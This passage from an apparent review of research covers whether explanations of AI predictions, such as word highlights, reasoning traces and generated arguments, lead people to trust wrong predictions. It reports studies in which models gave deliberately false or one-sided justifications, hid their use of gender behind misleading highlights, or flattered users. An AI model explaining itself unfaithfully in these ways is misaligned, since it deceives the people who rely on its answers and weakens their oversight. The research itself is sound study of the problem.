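More people found the explanations useful when an expert had made them, but their decisions were no better overall. Bansal and colleagues did not test the ratings for significance, because they hadn't planned hypotheses about them in advance.

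Equal overall accuracy doesn't rule out a difference in overreliance. If expert highlights had raised accuracy by one percentage point on the 42 right predictions and lowered it by five points on the 8 wrong ones, overall accuracy would have risen by only 0.04 points. Bansal and colleagues plot accuracy separately for right and wrong predictions, but their significance tests comparing expert and machine highlights pool all predictions.

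The adaptive format is also poorly suited to detecting overreliance. For each kind of review, 7 of the 8 wrong predictions fell below the confidence threshold, so when the model was wrong, people nearly always saw a good reason for the correct label next to the reason for the wrong one. The concern is that plausible highlights present only one side, and with expert highlights this happened for just one wrong prediction per task.

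The LIME highlights were probably quite plausible too. The team chose RoBERTa with LIME because human judges had consistently ranked it highest among the systems tested. People therefore liked the expert's highlights only somewhat more than LIME's. The formats also differed, since LIME picked several short phrases for each label and the expert picked just one.

### Explanations for the predicted label only

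Other groups saw explanations for the predicted label alone. These came from LIME for the reviews and from the expert for the LSAT. Compared with showing only Marvin's confidence, they generally helped when the prediction was right. When it was wrong, the results depended on the task:

| Task | Source of the explanation | Effect on accuracy when the prediction was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | LIME | Lower |
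| Book reviews | LIME | Higher, by 5% |
| LSAT questions | Expert | Lower |

These highlights made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. For beer reviews, people were right 88% of the time with the highlights and 89% with the model's confidence alone.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that book reviews were different because most people working alone had no trouble with the reviews that Marvin got wrong. Participants who saw Marvin make a few obvious mistakes may have learned to rely on it less. In a sample of comments, 30% of participants on book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% on beer reviews and 11% on the LSAT. One participant stopped taking Marvin's advice after getting two answers wrong.

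Participants found out after each review or question whether they were right, and earned more for correct decisions. Few people who use a classifier at work get such quick feedback. Without it, people might take longer to notice that a convincing highlight doesn't mean the prediction is right.

The LSAT result comes closest to showing that plausible but unfaithful explanations cause overreliance. The arguments for wrong answers were written to be plausible, and they could not have described how RoBERTa reached its prediction because their author didn't know how it did. But written arguments can persuade in ways that a few highlighted words can't. The beer review results do come from highlights, but these were produced by LIME, which is at least designed to describe the model.

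### Effects on self-reported trust

Neither experiment shows that plausible but unfaithful highlights raise self-reported trust. Pafla and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between human and machine highlights, but their groups were too small to detect a moderate one. Bansal and colleagues asked participants whether the AI and its explanations were useful. Those who saw expert highlights answered more favourably, but someone can find a highlight useful for skimming a review without trusting the model behind it. About three in ten of the participants who mentioned using highlights on reviews said they had used them to read faster.

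Misleading highlights can give people false beliefs about a particular property of a model. In a small study in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), three raters thought that gender had influenced 66% of a biased model's predictions when they saw its original highlights, but none when the highlights concealed its use of gender. Such a belief could matter a great deal to an auditor, but it needn't change how much people trust the model to be accurate, which is closer to what most trust questionnaires measure.

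Highlights may have little effect on such questionnaires partly because people judge a model mainly by whether they agree with it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found this for written explanations, even when the reasoning was flawed. If the same holds for highlights, a plausible highlight would raise trust mostly when it changed the reader's mind about the label.

### Effects on overreliance

The evidence for overreliance is stronger, but only when explanations are compared with no explanation. Explanations for the predicted label made people more likely to accept wrong predictions on beer reviews and LSAT questions, though not on book reviews. The estimates from the reading questions are mostly in the same direction but are not statistically significant.

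Studies of question answering describe similar mistakes. *HoT* (2025) tested highlights that mark supporting facts in a language model's answers. People who saw the highlights correctly judged 84% of the right answers but only 55% of the wrong ones, and the paper concludes that highlights tend to make users believe an answer is accurate. The highlights also made checking nearly 25% faster, so a designer might still want them where most answers are right.

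*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) found many cases in which people accepted a response because it seemed plausible, although neither the response nor its explanation answered the question. Shared words were another common cause of error. In one example, the evidence contained the correct answer, 15 teams, but the phrase "A total of 30 teams play in the National League" misled many people. About 50 questions accounted for most of the errors with each kind of explanation, and about 40 of these were the same for every kind. This suggests that the content of the evidence misled people more than its presentation did. However, a single annotator sorted the errors afterwards, so the analysis can't establish how often plausibility was the cause.

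There is no good evidence that unfaithful highlights cause more overreliance than faithful ones that look equally convincing. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between expert highlights and LIME's, and on the reading questions, estimated overreliance was about the same with human highlights as with conservative LRP. The faithfulness of the machine highlights is also uncertain. Pafla and colleagues chose conservative LRP because it had done well in other researchers' tests, and Bansal and colleagues chose LIME with RoBERTa because of how human judges ranked it.

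Faithfulness may make little difference to a single decision, because the reader can't see which model is behind the highlight. It could matter more over many reviews, since a faithful highlight for the name model would keep showing "Hanks" and the reader might notice the pattern.

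## Responses to highlights that contradict the reader's expectations

A reader who keeps seeing "Hanks" highlighted as the reason for positive labels can override the classifier, follow it anyway, or think of a reason the name might matter. Most experiments record only the final decision, which doesn't show how people dealt with the odd word. Chen, Liao and colleagues had people think aloud while they decided (*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, 2023).

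### Thinking aloud about biographies

The study had 26 participants. Half of them predicted people's incomes from a table of facts. The other 13 read online biographies and chose each person's profession from a list of five (psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor). They went through three steps:

1. Practise on five biographies and find out after each one whether the answer was right.
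2. Classify another 16 biographies without help or feedback.
3. Classify the same 16 again in a new order, thinking aloud, with an AI's prediction next to each one.

For eight of the 16 biographies, the screen also highlighted the ten words with the largest LIME scores, in red if they supported the prediction and in blue if they supported another profession. For the other eight, it showed the two most similar biographies from the training data, with their true labels and the AI's predictions for them.

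The AI was wrong about 6 of the 16 biographies, 3 with each display. Its usual accuracy was 75.4%, but Chen and colleagues included extra mistakes to study overreliance. The table adds up their counts of correct answers.

| Biographies and help | AI right | AI wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, alone | 47 of 65 (72%) | 17 of 39 (44%) | 64 of 104 (62%) |
| First set, with prediction and highlights | 58 of 65 (89%) | 9 of 39 (23%) | 67 of 104 (64%) |
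| Second set, alone | 41 of 65 (63%) | 20 of 39 (51%) | 61 of 104 (59%) |
| Second set, with prediction and similar biographies | 55 of 65 (85%) | 19 of 39 (49%) | 74 of 104 (71%) |

With highlights, people gained 11 correct answers when the AI was right and lost 8 when it was wrong, so they did only slightly better than on their own. With similar biographies, they gained 14 and lost 1.

These figures come from 13 people who each saw three wrong predictions with highlights, and Chen and colleagues ask readers to look at the trends rather than the p-values. The researchers advertised on Twitter and on message boards inside a large technology company. Of the people they selected, 73% had graduate degrees, and 73% either used machine learning tools often or considered themselves experts. Such people presumably know that a classifier can be wrong, which makes their overreliance more striking,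 but others may reason about highlights differently.

A more serious problem is that nobody saw the AI's prediction by itself, so the prediction rather than the highlights could have caused the fall from 17 correct answers to 9. The results for similar biographies suggest that the display matters, but those biographies were shown with their true labels, which gave people new evidence about the answer.

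### Three grounds for overriding the AI

Chen and colleagues use "intuition" to mean the beliefs and rules of thumb that people bring to a decision. They found three kinds, each of which sometimes led people to override the AI.

Participants' intuition about the outcome affected how they responded to the AI. One participant thought a biography was related to medicine and said it "doesn't really sound like a professor", which was the AI's prediction. People who felt sure of their answer tended to discount the AI, while those who felt unsure studied the explanation more closely and usually accepted the prediction if they found nothing to object to. When the AI was wrong, people who saw highlights answered correctly in 7 of the 17 cases they had got right on their own, but in only 2 of the 22 they had got wrong.

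People also had intuitions about features, meaning which words matter and how they combine. When one biography described an "adjunct clinical lecturer", a participant noticed that the AI had highlighted "university" but not "adjunct", and took this as a sign that the person wasn't really a professor. An odd highlight can lead a reader to override a prediction because she compares the highlighted words with the ones she would have used and counts a mismatch against the AI. Belief bias similarly leads people to mark down an attribution method for highlighting unexpected words.

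Objecting to an explanation helped in some cases and hurt in others. Across both tasks, people looking at word or feature scores corrected a mistake they shared with the AI only three times, and in all three cases they disagreed with the scores. But they also abandoned six correct answers that the AI agreed with, mainly because they objected to a detail of the explanation, such as the exact weight of one feature.

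The third kind was intuition about the AI's limits. Some participants discounted predictions when the explanation weighted gender heavily, or expected the AI to do badly on biographies with an unusual format. Others looked for signs that a particular prediction was unreliable, the clearest being that the AI had misclassified both of the similar biographies on the screen. This happened for 10 of the biographies that the AI got wrong and none that it got right, and people answered correctly in 9 of those 10 cases.

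### Why people followed wrong predictions anyway

Highlights seem to have made it harder for people to form their own view. They appear on the text itself, so readers see them before they have finished reading. One participant complained that highlights made them "think less", even when the highlighted words were uninformative, and another scanned the coloured words instead of reading more. Readers could more easily ignore the similar biographies until they had formed an opinion.

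In ten cases, people who had classified a biography correctly on their own gave a wrong answer after seeing the AI's mistaken prediction with highlights. Their comments fall into three groups:

| What they said | Cases |
|---|---|
| They had only a weak intuition about the answer | 3 |
| They agreed with the explanation | 3 |
| They disagreed with the explanation, for example because the highlighted words seemed meaningless | 4 |

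In the last four cases, people noticed that the highlight was odd and followed the AI anyway, so an implausible highlight doesn't reliably protect people from a wrong prediction. Four cases are too few to estimate how common this is.

Inattention is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because thinking aloud probably made people more attentive than they would be at work. LIME may also have contributed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't completely faithful, so some of the meaningless words may have had little to do with the prediction. A reader could reasonably ignore such words, but they gave her no reason to accept the label.

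Participants' preferences poorly predicted which display helped them. Across both tasks, 11 participants preferred word or feature scores, often because the scores were quicker to take in, but 7 of those 11 made better decisions with similar examples.

### Reasons invented for odd words

Readers can also make an odd highlight seem sensible by supplying a reason themselves. When the AI predicted "professor" and highlighted medical words, one of Chen and colleagues' participants made the label more specific to fit the highlights, deciding that the person could be a "medical professor", and accepted the prediction. This was a reasonable guess, but nothing on the screen showed that the AI had combined the two ideas.

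It can be hard to guess why an unexpected word is predictive. In one collection of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" is a sign that a review is fake. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (Qu, Guo and Wang, 2025) attributes this to fake reviewers' habit of giving a hotel's full name, including the city. The paper cites earlier work to warn that readers may settle on a wrong reason if nobody explains such words, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

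For example, a reader might suppose that hotels in Chicago buy more fake reviews than hotels elsewhere. This can't be why the classifier learned the word "Chicago", because all its training reviews, genuine and fake, were of Chicago hotels. Even if she guessed the correct reason, she might then expect "Houston" to count against a review of a Houston hotel in the same way, but a classifier trained on individual words in reviews of Chicago hotels has had little chance to learn that.

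Some readers take the AI's use of a feature as evidence that the feature is relevant, so a highlight doesn't alert them to a bad reason. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), a study of loan predictions, many participants who saw that gender had affected a prediction said they tried to ignore it. But one agreed that a man would repay his loan because, according to the AI, "male gender is more likely to complete loan".

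### Gendered words as the reason for a job

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested odd highlights on a much larger scale. They asked 600 people to decide whether each of 14 short biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher, with a small bonus for each correct answer. Everyone saw the same AI predictions, but one group saw no highlights, which provided a comparison that Chen and colleagues' experiment lacked.

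Each of the other two groups saw highlights from a different classifier. One used only job-related words such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The other used only words that predict a person's gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", and less obvious words such as "dance" and "engineering". Schoeffer and colleagues picked biographies for which both classifiers predicted the same job with similar confidence. They used logistic regression, which adds up word weights as the name model does, to ensure that the highlights were faithful. The gendered highlights were therefore good evidence that the second classifier relied on words it shouldn't use to predict someone's job.

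The AI's mistakes followed gender stereotypes:

| Person in the biography | AI's prediction | Number of biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, teacher | Teacher (right) | 3 |
| Woman, professor | Teacher (wrong) | 3 |
| Woman, professor | Professor (right) | 1 |
| Man, professor | Professor (right) | 3 |
| Man, teacher | Professor (wrong) | 3 |
| Man, teacher | Teacher (right) | 1 |

People who saw gendered highlights rated the AI less fair than people who saw job-related ones (2.54 against 3.53 out of 5), and they overrode it significantly more often. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary of the research, reports a difference of 4.5 percentage points. Over 14 biographies each, that is about six extra overrides for every ten people.

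People who saw gendered highlights overrode significantly more correct predictions than people who saw no highlights. Their extra overrides did not fall mainly on wrong predictions, and the ratio of good overrides to bad ones did not improve. Accuracy was 59.5% without highlights, 56.9% with job-related highlights and 58.0% with gendered ones, and these differences were not statistically significant.

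The choice of biographies helps explain this result. Anyone who accepted all 14 predictions would have been right about 8 people. Someone who suspected the AI of stereotyping might have reversed every prediction that a woman was a teacher or a man was a professor. That would have corrected all six mistakes but spoiled six correct predictions, again leaving 8 right. Suspicion of stereotyping therefore couldn't raise accuracy by itself. To do better, people had to find evidence of the person's job in the biography, and the gendered highlights drew their attention to other words.

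The overrides changed who was misclassified. Without highlights, people misclassified 41.3% of female professors as teachers, compared with 21.9% of male professors. Gendered highlights halved this gap, from 19.3 to 9.7 percentage points, because people who saw them overrode more of the stereotypical predictions. An employer might well value more equal errors, but the smaller gap doesn't show that people had learned to spot the AI's errors.

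Job-related highlights had the opposite effect. Compared with people who saw no highlights, people who saw them corrected significantly fewer of the predictions that mislabeled male teachers as professors, and the gaps between men and women grew. These highlights were plausible and faithful, which suggests that a plausible highlight can make people less critical even when it is faithful.

People who rated the AI as less fair overrode it more often, from 31% of its predictions among those who gave the highest ratings to 52% among those who gave the lowest. People who saw gendered highlights overrode right and wrong predictions about equally often.

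People still had reason to distrust the gendered classifier. If they relied on it to judge applicants without using gender, it broke the "contract" in Jacovi, Miller and colleagues' account of trust, even when its labels were right. It also performed worse on ordinary biographies, with an F1 score of 0.77 compared with 0.87 for the job-related classifier. The experiment hid this difference by using only biographies on which the two agreed. Someone choosing between the classifiers should have preferred the job-related one, but could not have told from the gendered highlights which of the 14 labels to change.

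### Surprise at the prediction itself

People may react more strongly to an unexpected prediction than to an unexpected explanation. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) studied this with job applications instead of highlighted text. They asked 218 people to rate six applicants' suitability for a job from 0 to 100%, using each applicant's CV and an algorithm's score. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five qualifications had affected each score.

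After rating each applicant, people said whether the algorithm's score was what they had expected. Hunsicker and colleagues call an unexpected score an expectation violation, and they propose that it affects trust as follows:

1. The decision-maker forms a view of the applicant from the CV.
2. She compares the algorithm's score with that view.
3. If the two differ, the score violates her expectations.
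4. She trusts the algorithm less and moves further from its score.

The results mostly fit this account. Inaccurate scores violated expectations more than accurate ones (3.36 against 2.74 out of 5), and this difference statistically accounted for the whole effect of accuracy on self-reported trust. Inaccuracy also made people move about 12 points further from the algorithm's score, and expectation violation accounted for about 5 of those points.

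People answered the questions about expectations and trust at the same time, so the analysis can't show that expectations influenced trust. The researchers had also registered a different causal order before the study, and settled on this one while writing the paper.

The researchers had expected the bar charts to help people notice the inaccurate scores, because the charts for those scores contradicted the CVs. In one case, the chart showed an applicant's final grade counting strongly against the applicant, although the CV gave an above-average grade. But the charts did not increase expectation violations. People who saw them stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who didn't, and also felt they understood the algorithm better.

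The mechanism could explain some of what Chen and colleagues saw, although bar charts of qualifications differ from highlighted words, and the scores were wrong by an unusually large amount, always in the same direction. A reader who is sure that a biography describes a physician will be surprised by the label "professor" whatever the highlight shows. A reader who has no idea of the occupation can't compare the label with her own answer, so she has to judge it by the highlight, and an odd highlighted word may confuse her without suggesting a different answer.

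### When an odd highlight justifies distrust

An odd highlight is a reason to doubt a prediction only if odd highlights are more common on wrong predictions than on right ones. Readers can't tell whether this is true from how strange the highlight looks.

Suppose that a classifier is right 80% of the time, and that readers find the highlight odd on 20% of its correct predictions and 60% of its wrong ones. These figures are invented. Out of 100 predictions:

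| | Odd highlight | Ordinary highlight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction correct | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Prediction wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **Total** | **28** | **72** | **100** |

Of the 28 predictions with odd highlights, 16 are correct, or 57%. An odd highlight therefore lowers the chance that the prediction is correct from 80% to 57%, and an ordinary one raises it to 89%. In general, if $a$ is the classifier's accuracy, $c$ the share of correct predictions with odd highlights and $w$ the share of wrong predictions with odd highlights, then

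$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{odd}) = \frac{a\,c}{a\,c + (1-a)\,w}$$

When $c$ and $w$ are equal, they cancel out and the chance stays at $a$. The table below keeps the accuracy at 80% and varies $c$ and $w$.

| Odd among correct predictions | Odd among wrong predictions | Chance correct if odd | Chance correct if ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 40% | 90% |
| 20% | 60% | 57% | 89% |
| 30% | 30% | 80% | 80% |
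| 40% | 20% | 89% | 75% |

In the last row, an odd highlight is a good sign. This could happen if a classifier had learned to use strong evidence that people overlook.

Even a useful warning may not justify reversing the label, because the prediction is still 57% likely to be right. If there are only two labels and the reader reverses all 28 predictions with odd highlights, she corrects 12 mistakes but makes 16 correct labels wrong, so accuracy falls from 80% to 76%. With a classifier that is right 80% of the time, reversing the label improves accuracy only if odd highlights are more than four times as common on wrong predictions as on right ones.

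When the highlights look odd, the reader would usually do better to read the text again and decide for herself. This helps if she classifies more than 57% of those texts correctly. If she gets 75% right, for example, she classifies 21 of the 28 correctly, compared with the classifier's 16, and overall accuracy rises to 85%. But if odd highlights are equally common on right and wrong predictions, she has to get more than 80% of those texts right to improve on the classifier.

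In Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment, every biography in the gendered group had gendered highlights, so participants couldn't use their presence to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Random highlights, which lowered trust in Papenmeier and colleagues' middle classifier, don't help with this either, because they look equally strange whether the prediction is right or wrong.

Chen and colleagues counted a highlight as a sign of unreliability if the scores for and against the prediction nearly balanced. Unlike oddness, this sign was informative. Their figures for the biographies add up to nearly balanced highlights for 21 of the 39 wrong predictions (54%) but only 10 of the 65 right ones (15%). At the classifier's usual accuracy of 75.4%, such a highlight would lower the chance of a correct prediction to about 47%, and any other highlight would raise it to about 85%.

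People hardly used balanced highlights as a sign that the model was torn between professions. When the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer in 5 of the 21 cases with balanced highlights and 4 of the 18 others, almost the same rate. The researchers chose their definition of "balanced" after hearing what participants said, and some biographies may appear in the counts more than once, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A designer who wanted readers to notice the model's indecision could show its confidence instead of leaving them to compare the red and blue words.

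Developers can measure whether odd highlights are informative before anyone relies on them. Chen and colleagues suggest asking the intended users to rate how reasonable the explanations are, then checking how well the ratings predict the model's errors on test data. But people may call a highlight odd because they disagree with the label, as Pafla and colleagues' ratings suggest. The ratings could then predict errors well even if the highlights added nothing to what readers learned from the text. To check for this, developers could also ask a separate group to judge the labels without highlights, and see whether the oddness ratings predict errors better than those judgements do.

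A sentiment model that relies on actors' names might highlight "Hanks" in every review that mentions him. If most of his films get good reviews, most of the model's positive predictions for them will be correct, and the reader can't tell from the unexpected highlight alone which ones are wrong. But she can check whether the rest of the review supports the label. In "Hanks sleepwalks through a dull thriller", the words beside the name give her a good reason to change it.

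## Trust in explanations from large language models

A large language model can explain a label in sentences instead of marking words. Suppose it labels "Hanks gives a truly superb performance in a thin plot" as positive mainly because of the actor's name. If a user asks for a reason, the model might generate "The reviewer's strong praise for the acting outweighs the complaint about the plot." Like highlighting "superb performance", this explanation is plausible but unfaithful because it leaves out the actor's name.

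A highlight contains only words from the review, whereas a written explanation can include general knowledge, inferences or invented facts. This makes a written explanation harder to test. A researcher can delete highlighted words from the review and run the model again, but with a written explanation she first has to decide which words it refers to. But a written explanation can also describe things a highlight can't, such as how the praise and the complaint combined.

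Written explanations are plausible almost by default. An attribution method can highlight a fragment such as "gives a in plot", and the reader can at least see that something is odd. Language models rarely generate anything so strange, because developers train them to produce coherent and helpful text. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that these models tend to agree with users or flatter them, so the explanations often fit what users already believe.

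### Explanations for answers that people couldn't check

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied whether explanations help people spot an AI's mistakes when they can't work out the answer themselves. They recruited 125 high-school graduates online and showed each one eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that generates a long stretch of working before it answers. Four of the eight answers were right. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned $0.25 for every correct judgement, on top of a $3 base payment.

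Each group of 25 people saw one of these displays:

- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's reasoning trace, which is the full working it generated
- the answer with a summary of the trace by another model, GPT-4o-mini
- the answer with an argument for it by DeepSeek V3
- the answer with V3's arguments both for and against it

V3 received only the problem and R1's answer. For the one-sided display, it was instructed to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't. These arguments could match R1's reasoning only by coincidence, much like human highlights presented as the AI's.

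Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If $a$ is the AI's accuracy, $c$ the share of right answers that people accept and $m$ the share of wrong answers that they accept, then

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{(1-a)\,m}{a\,c + (1-a)\,m}$$

Overreliance is $m$ alone. The last column of the table shows how often people said the explanation helped them understand how the model reached its answer.

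| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements | Explanation helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

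Palod and colleagues found that false trust was highest when people saw the answer alone, which they attribute to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. Reasoning traces raised the acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left the acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The table therefore doesn't really support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that both increase false trust.

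Only the one-sided argument increased overreliance, by 4 percentage points. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so this is a difference of about four judgements and could be due to chance. Arguments on both sides reduced overreliance by 7 points, which could also be due to chance. These two-sided arguments improved judgements of both right and wrong answers, and so did the summaries, although Palod and colleagues state that only the two-sided arguments did.

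False trust is a poor measure of whether explanations lead people to accept mistakes, because it falls whenever people accept more right answers. This is why false trust was 5 points lower with reasoning traces than with the answer alone, even though overreliance was the same. It also depends heavily on the AI's accuracy. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and acceptance rates had stayed the same, false trust would have been about 9% with the answer alone and 7% with reasoning traces.

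In the ratings of helpfulness, people most often said they understood how R1 had reached its answer when they read an argument from a different model, which had no access to R1's reasoning trace. They said so least often when they read the trace itself. Traces are long and repetitive, so readability probably explains much of the gap, but the result suggests that people's sense of understanding a model is weak evidence that they understand it.

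Unhelpful traces may have given readers a slight warning that an answer was wrong. People accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't. The published figures imply that 56% of answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with 45% of those with helpful ones. For V3's one-sided arguments, the shares were 53% and 49%, so these polished arguments gave almost no warning. However, people rated the explanations after judging the answers, so they may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

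### Persuasion on questions of common sense

People depend on an AI's help with exam problems, but written arguments also influence them on questions where they need little help. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of the plausibility of answers to multiple-choice common-sense questions. On average, a language model's argument for an answer raised its rating, and an argument against it lowered the rating. Another 13,600 ratings from language models showed similar shifts.

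"Plausible" here describes the answer rather than the explanation. The arguments were for or against an answer, so the experiment measures how persuasive they were, not whether they were faithful.

Herrewijnen and colleagues cite this study and *When AI Persuades* (2026), a paper on adversarial explanations by Fan, Zhang and Yuan, as evidence that people often find a model's explanation persuasive even when its prediction is wrong. They also cite Fan, Zhang and Yuan for the worry that such explanations make errors harder to detect.

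### False explanations, alone and side by side

In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine being reporters who used AI assistants to choose headlines. Participants read responses in 11 styles from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Some responses gave a headline without a reason, some explained it before or after stating it, and some gave an explanation that the researchers had told the model to make false.

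Participants first rated each response from 1 to 5 on whether it made sense, whether it was useful and whether they trusted the assistant. They then ranked groups of responses by trustworthiness. The table gives the results for responses that did not draw on the writer's earlier articles.

| Comparison | Trust when rated separately | Trust when ranked side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary against deliberately false explanation | No significant difference | Ordinary explanation higher |
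| Deliberately false explanation against a mere claim of careful thought | No significant difference | False explanation higher |
| Explanation before against after the headline | No significant difference | No significant difference |

When people saw responses separately, they gave an average rating close to 4 out of 5 and rated false explanations no lower than others. When they saw responses side by side, they preferred the ordinary explanations but still trusted a false explanation more than no explanation. Sharma and colleagues infer that people can identify misleading responses by comparison but are poor at catching deception in a single response.

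The comparisons may be weaker evidence than that suggests. A ranking forces people to choose, so it can turn a slight preference into a consistent difference. The false explanations may also have seemed less relevant, in which case people were ranking plausibility, the same problem as with random highlights. Nobody tested whether the ordinary explanations were faithful, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed these reflected the model's reasoning.

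The separate ratings are closer to everyday use, since people usually see one response at a time. In that setting, the experiment shows no sign that a false explanation reduces people's self-reported trust in a model.

A comparison helps more when the explanation states a weakness. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed crowd workers pairs of answers to 30 questions. A language model had based the better answer on relevant documents, and the worse one on partly relevant documents or on its training alone. People trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations, and in 165 with truthful explanations.

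For some of the worse answers, the explanation stated that the answer had "no traceable origin", so readers didn't have to detect this themselves. Even so, they preferred the worse answer or neither in 135 comparisons, and their comments often praised clear or practical advice. Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 60% of the judgements, so the exact figures may not generalise.

### Highlights within a written answer

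In *HoT*, a model repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then writes out its working with matching tags wherever it uses those facts. Software turns the tags into coloured highlights, so a reader can trace a number in the working back to the question.

An experiment with 63 students tested how the highlights affected checking. Each student judged whether ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct, with at most two minutes per question. Some saw the highlights, and others saw the same text without them.

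| Display | Right answers judged correctly | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With highlights | 84.5% | 54.8% | 47 seconds |
| Without highlights | 78.8% | 72.2% | 62 seconds |

Highlights increased overreliance from 28% to 45%. This is some of the best evidence that highlights can cause overreliance, because both groups saw the same text and people were assigned to them at random. If the groups were about equal in size and the paper's reported spreads are standard deviations between users, the difference on wrong answers is about 2.6 standard errors. The difference on right answers is less than one standard error, so the benefit is less certain than the harm.

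If both differences are real, highlights improve people's judgements overall only when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. With a model that is right 90% of the time, people would judge 81.5% of its answers correctly with highlights and 78.2% without. But they would be right about 90% if they accepted every answer without reading it. The main reason to check such a model's answers is to catch its mistakes, and people caught fewer of them with highlights.

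The experiment doesn't show that unfaithfulness caused the extra overreliance. In the examples they gave the model, the researchers tagged a phrase if the question would be unanswerable without it, a criterion that depends on the question rather than the model. The tags did influence the model to some extent. When the researchers scrambled the tags in the examples, the model's accuracy fell by 2.1 points, although it remained 1.2 points above that of ordinary prompting. This doesn't show whether the model used any particular fact that it tagged. The model may also copy facts correctly but combine them wrongly, and colouring those facts could make the mistake look well supported.

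### Whether readers can follow reasoning text

Reasoning traces look like a better source of faithful explanations because the model generates them before the answer and can use them to reach it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a trace affected later ones. They used traces from DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 on 15 simple maths problems and worked out the influences as follows:

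1. Pick a target sentence and remove one earlier sentence, leaving the rest in place.
2. Have the model generate the target sentence again, with no randomness.
3. Have another language model score how similar the old and new sentences are in meaning, from 0 to 10. A score of 2 or less counts as a change and 8 or more as no change.

If the meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced the target.

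Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions. Each question gave a target sentence from a model's reasoning trace and four earlier sentences, only one of which influenced the target, and showed how the target would change without that sentence. On average, people identified the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody exceeded 48%. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. People scored 37.8% on R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing.

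One question shows why the task was so hard. In a problem about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, is an obvious choice.

Removing the restatement changed nothing, perhaps because the problem still gave the distance. Deletion tests have the same weakness when a review contains both "superb" and "masterpiece". Removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" changed what the model generated next, but not necessarily how it solved the problem. So readers may have understood the solution and still failed the test. The result is better evidence that people can't predict how a model will continue a text than that they misunderstand its solution.

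*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) offers an account of why reasoning text can mislead. It compares the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard before each reset. The words let the person continue the work, but they needn't record every calculation and may not have their usual meaning. For example, a program could compute the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 while writing down 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, if it subtracts ten from each number it reads.

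The analogy shows that a trace can be useful to the model without being a faithful explanation, but not how often this happens. Researchers have to measure that by changing the trace and seeing whether the answer changes.

### What carries over from highlights

People also prefer familiar reasons when explanations come from large language models. They rated V3's arguments as more helpful than R1's working, just as they rated highlights from other people as more helpful than those from an attribution method. In both cases, the preferred explanation had the weaker connection to the model it supposedly explained.

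These experiments share the main gap in the earlier evidence, since none compares a faithful written explanation with an unfaithful one that is equally convincing. Palod and colleagues come closest. Their participants accepted 54% of wrong answers after reading R1's trace and 58% after reading V3's argument, but the two displays differed in length and style, and nobody established that the traces were faithful.

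Results that depend on implausible highlights apply less well to explanations from large language models. Highlighting random words lowered trust in Papenmeier and colleagues' medium-accuracy classifier because the highlights looked like nonsense, whereas Sharma and colleagues' false explanations read well enough to receive ordinary ratings. The distortions that word length and shading cause in highlights don't apply to plain sentences, and rankings of attribution methods don't show whether a written explanation is faithful.

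The tasks also differ. Most people can judge the sentiment of a film review, but few of Palod and colleagues' participants could solve the exam problems. Some of the apparent effect of written explanations may therefore come from how hard the answers were to check. The models in these experiments are also much weaker than the strongest ones of 2026. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes but explain them more convincingly, so it's hard to predict how overreliance will change.

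### Uses for a plausible explanation

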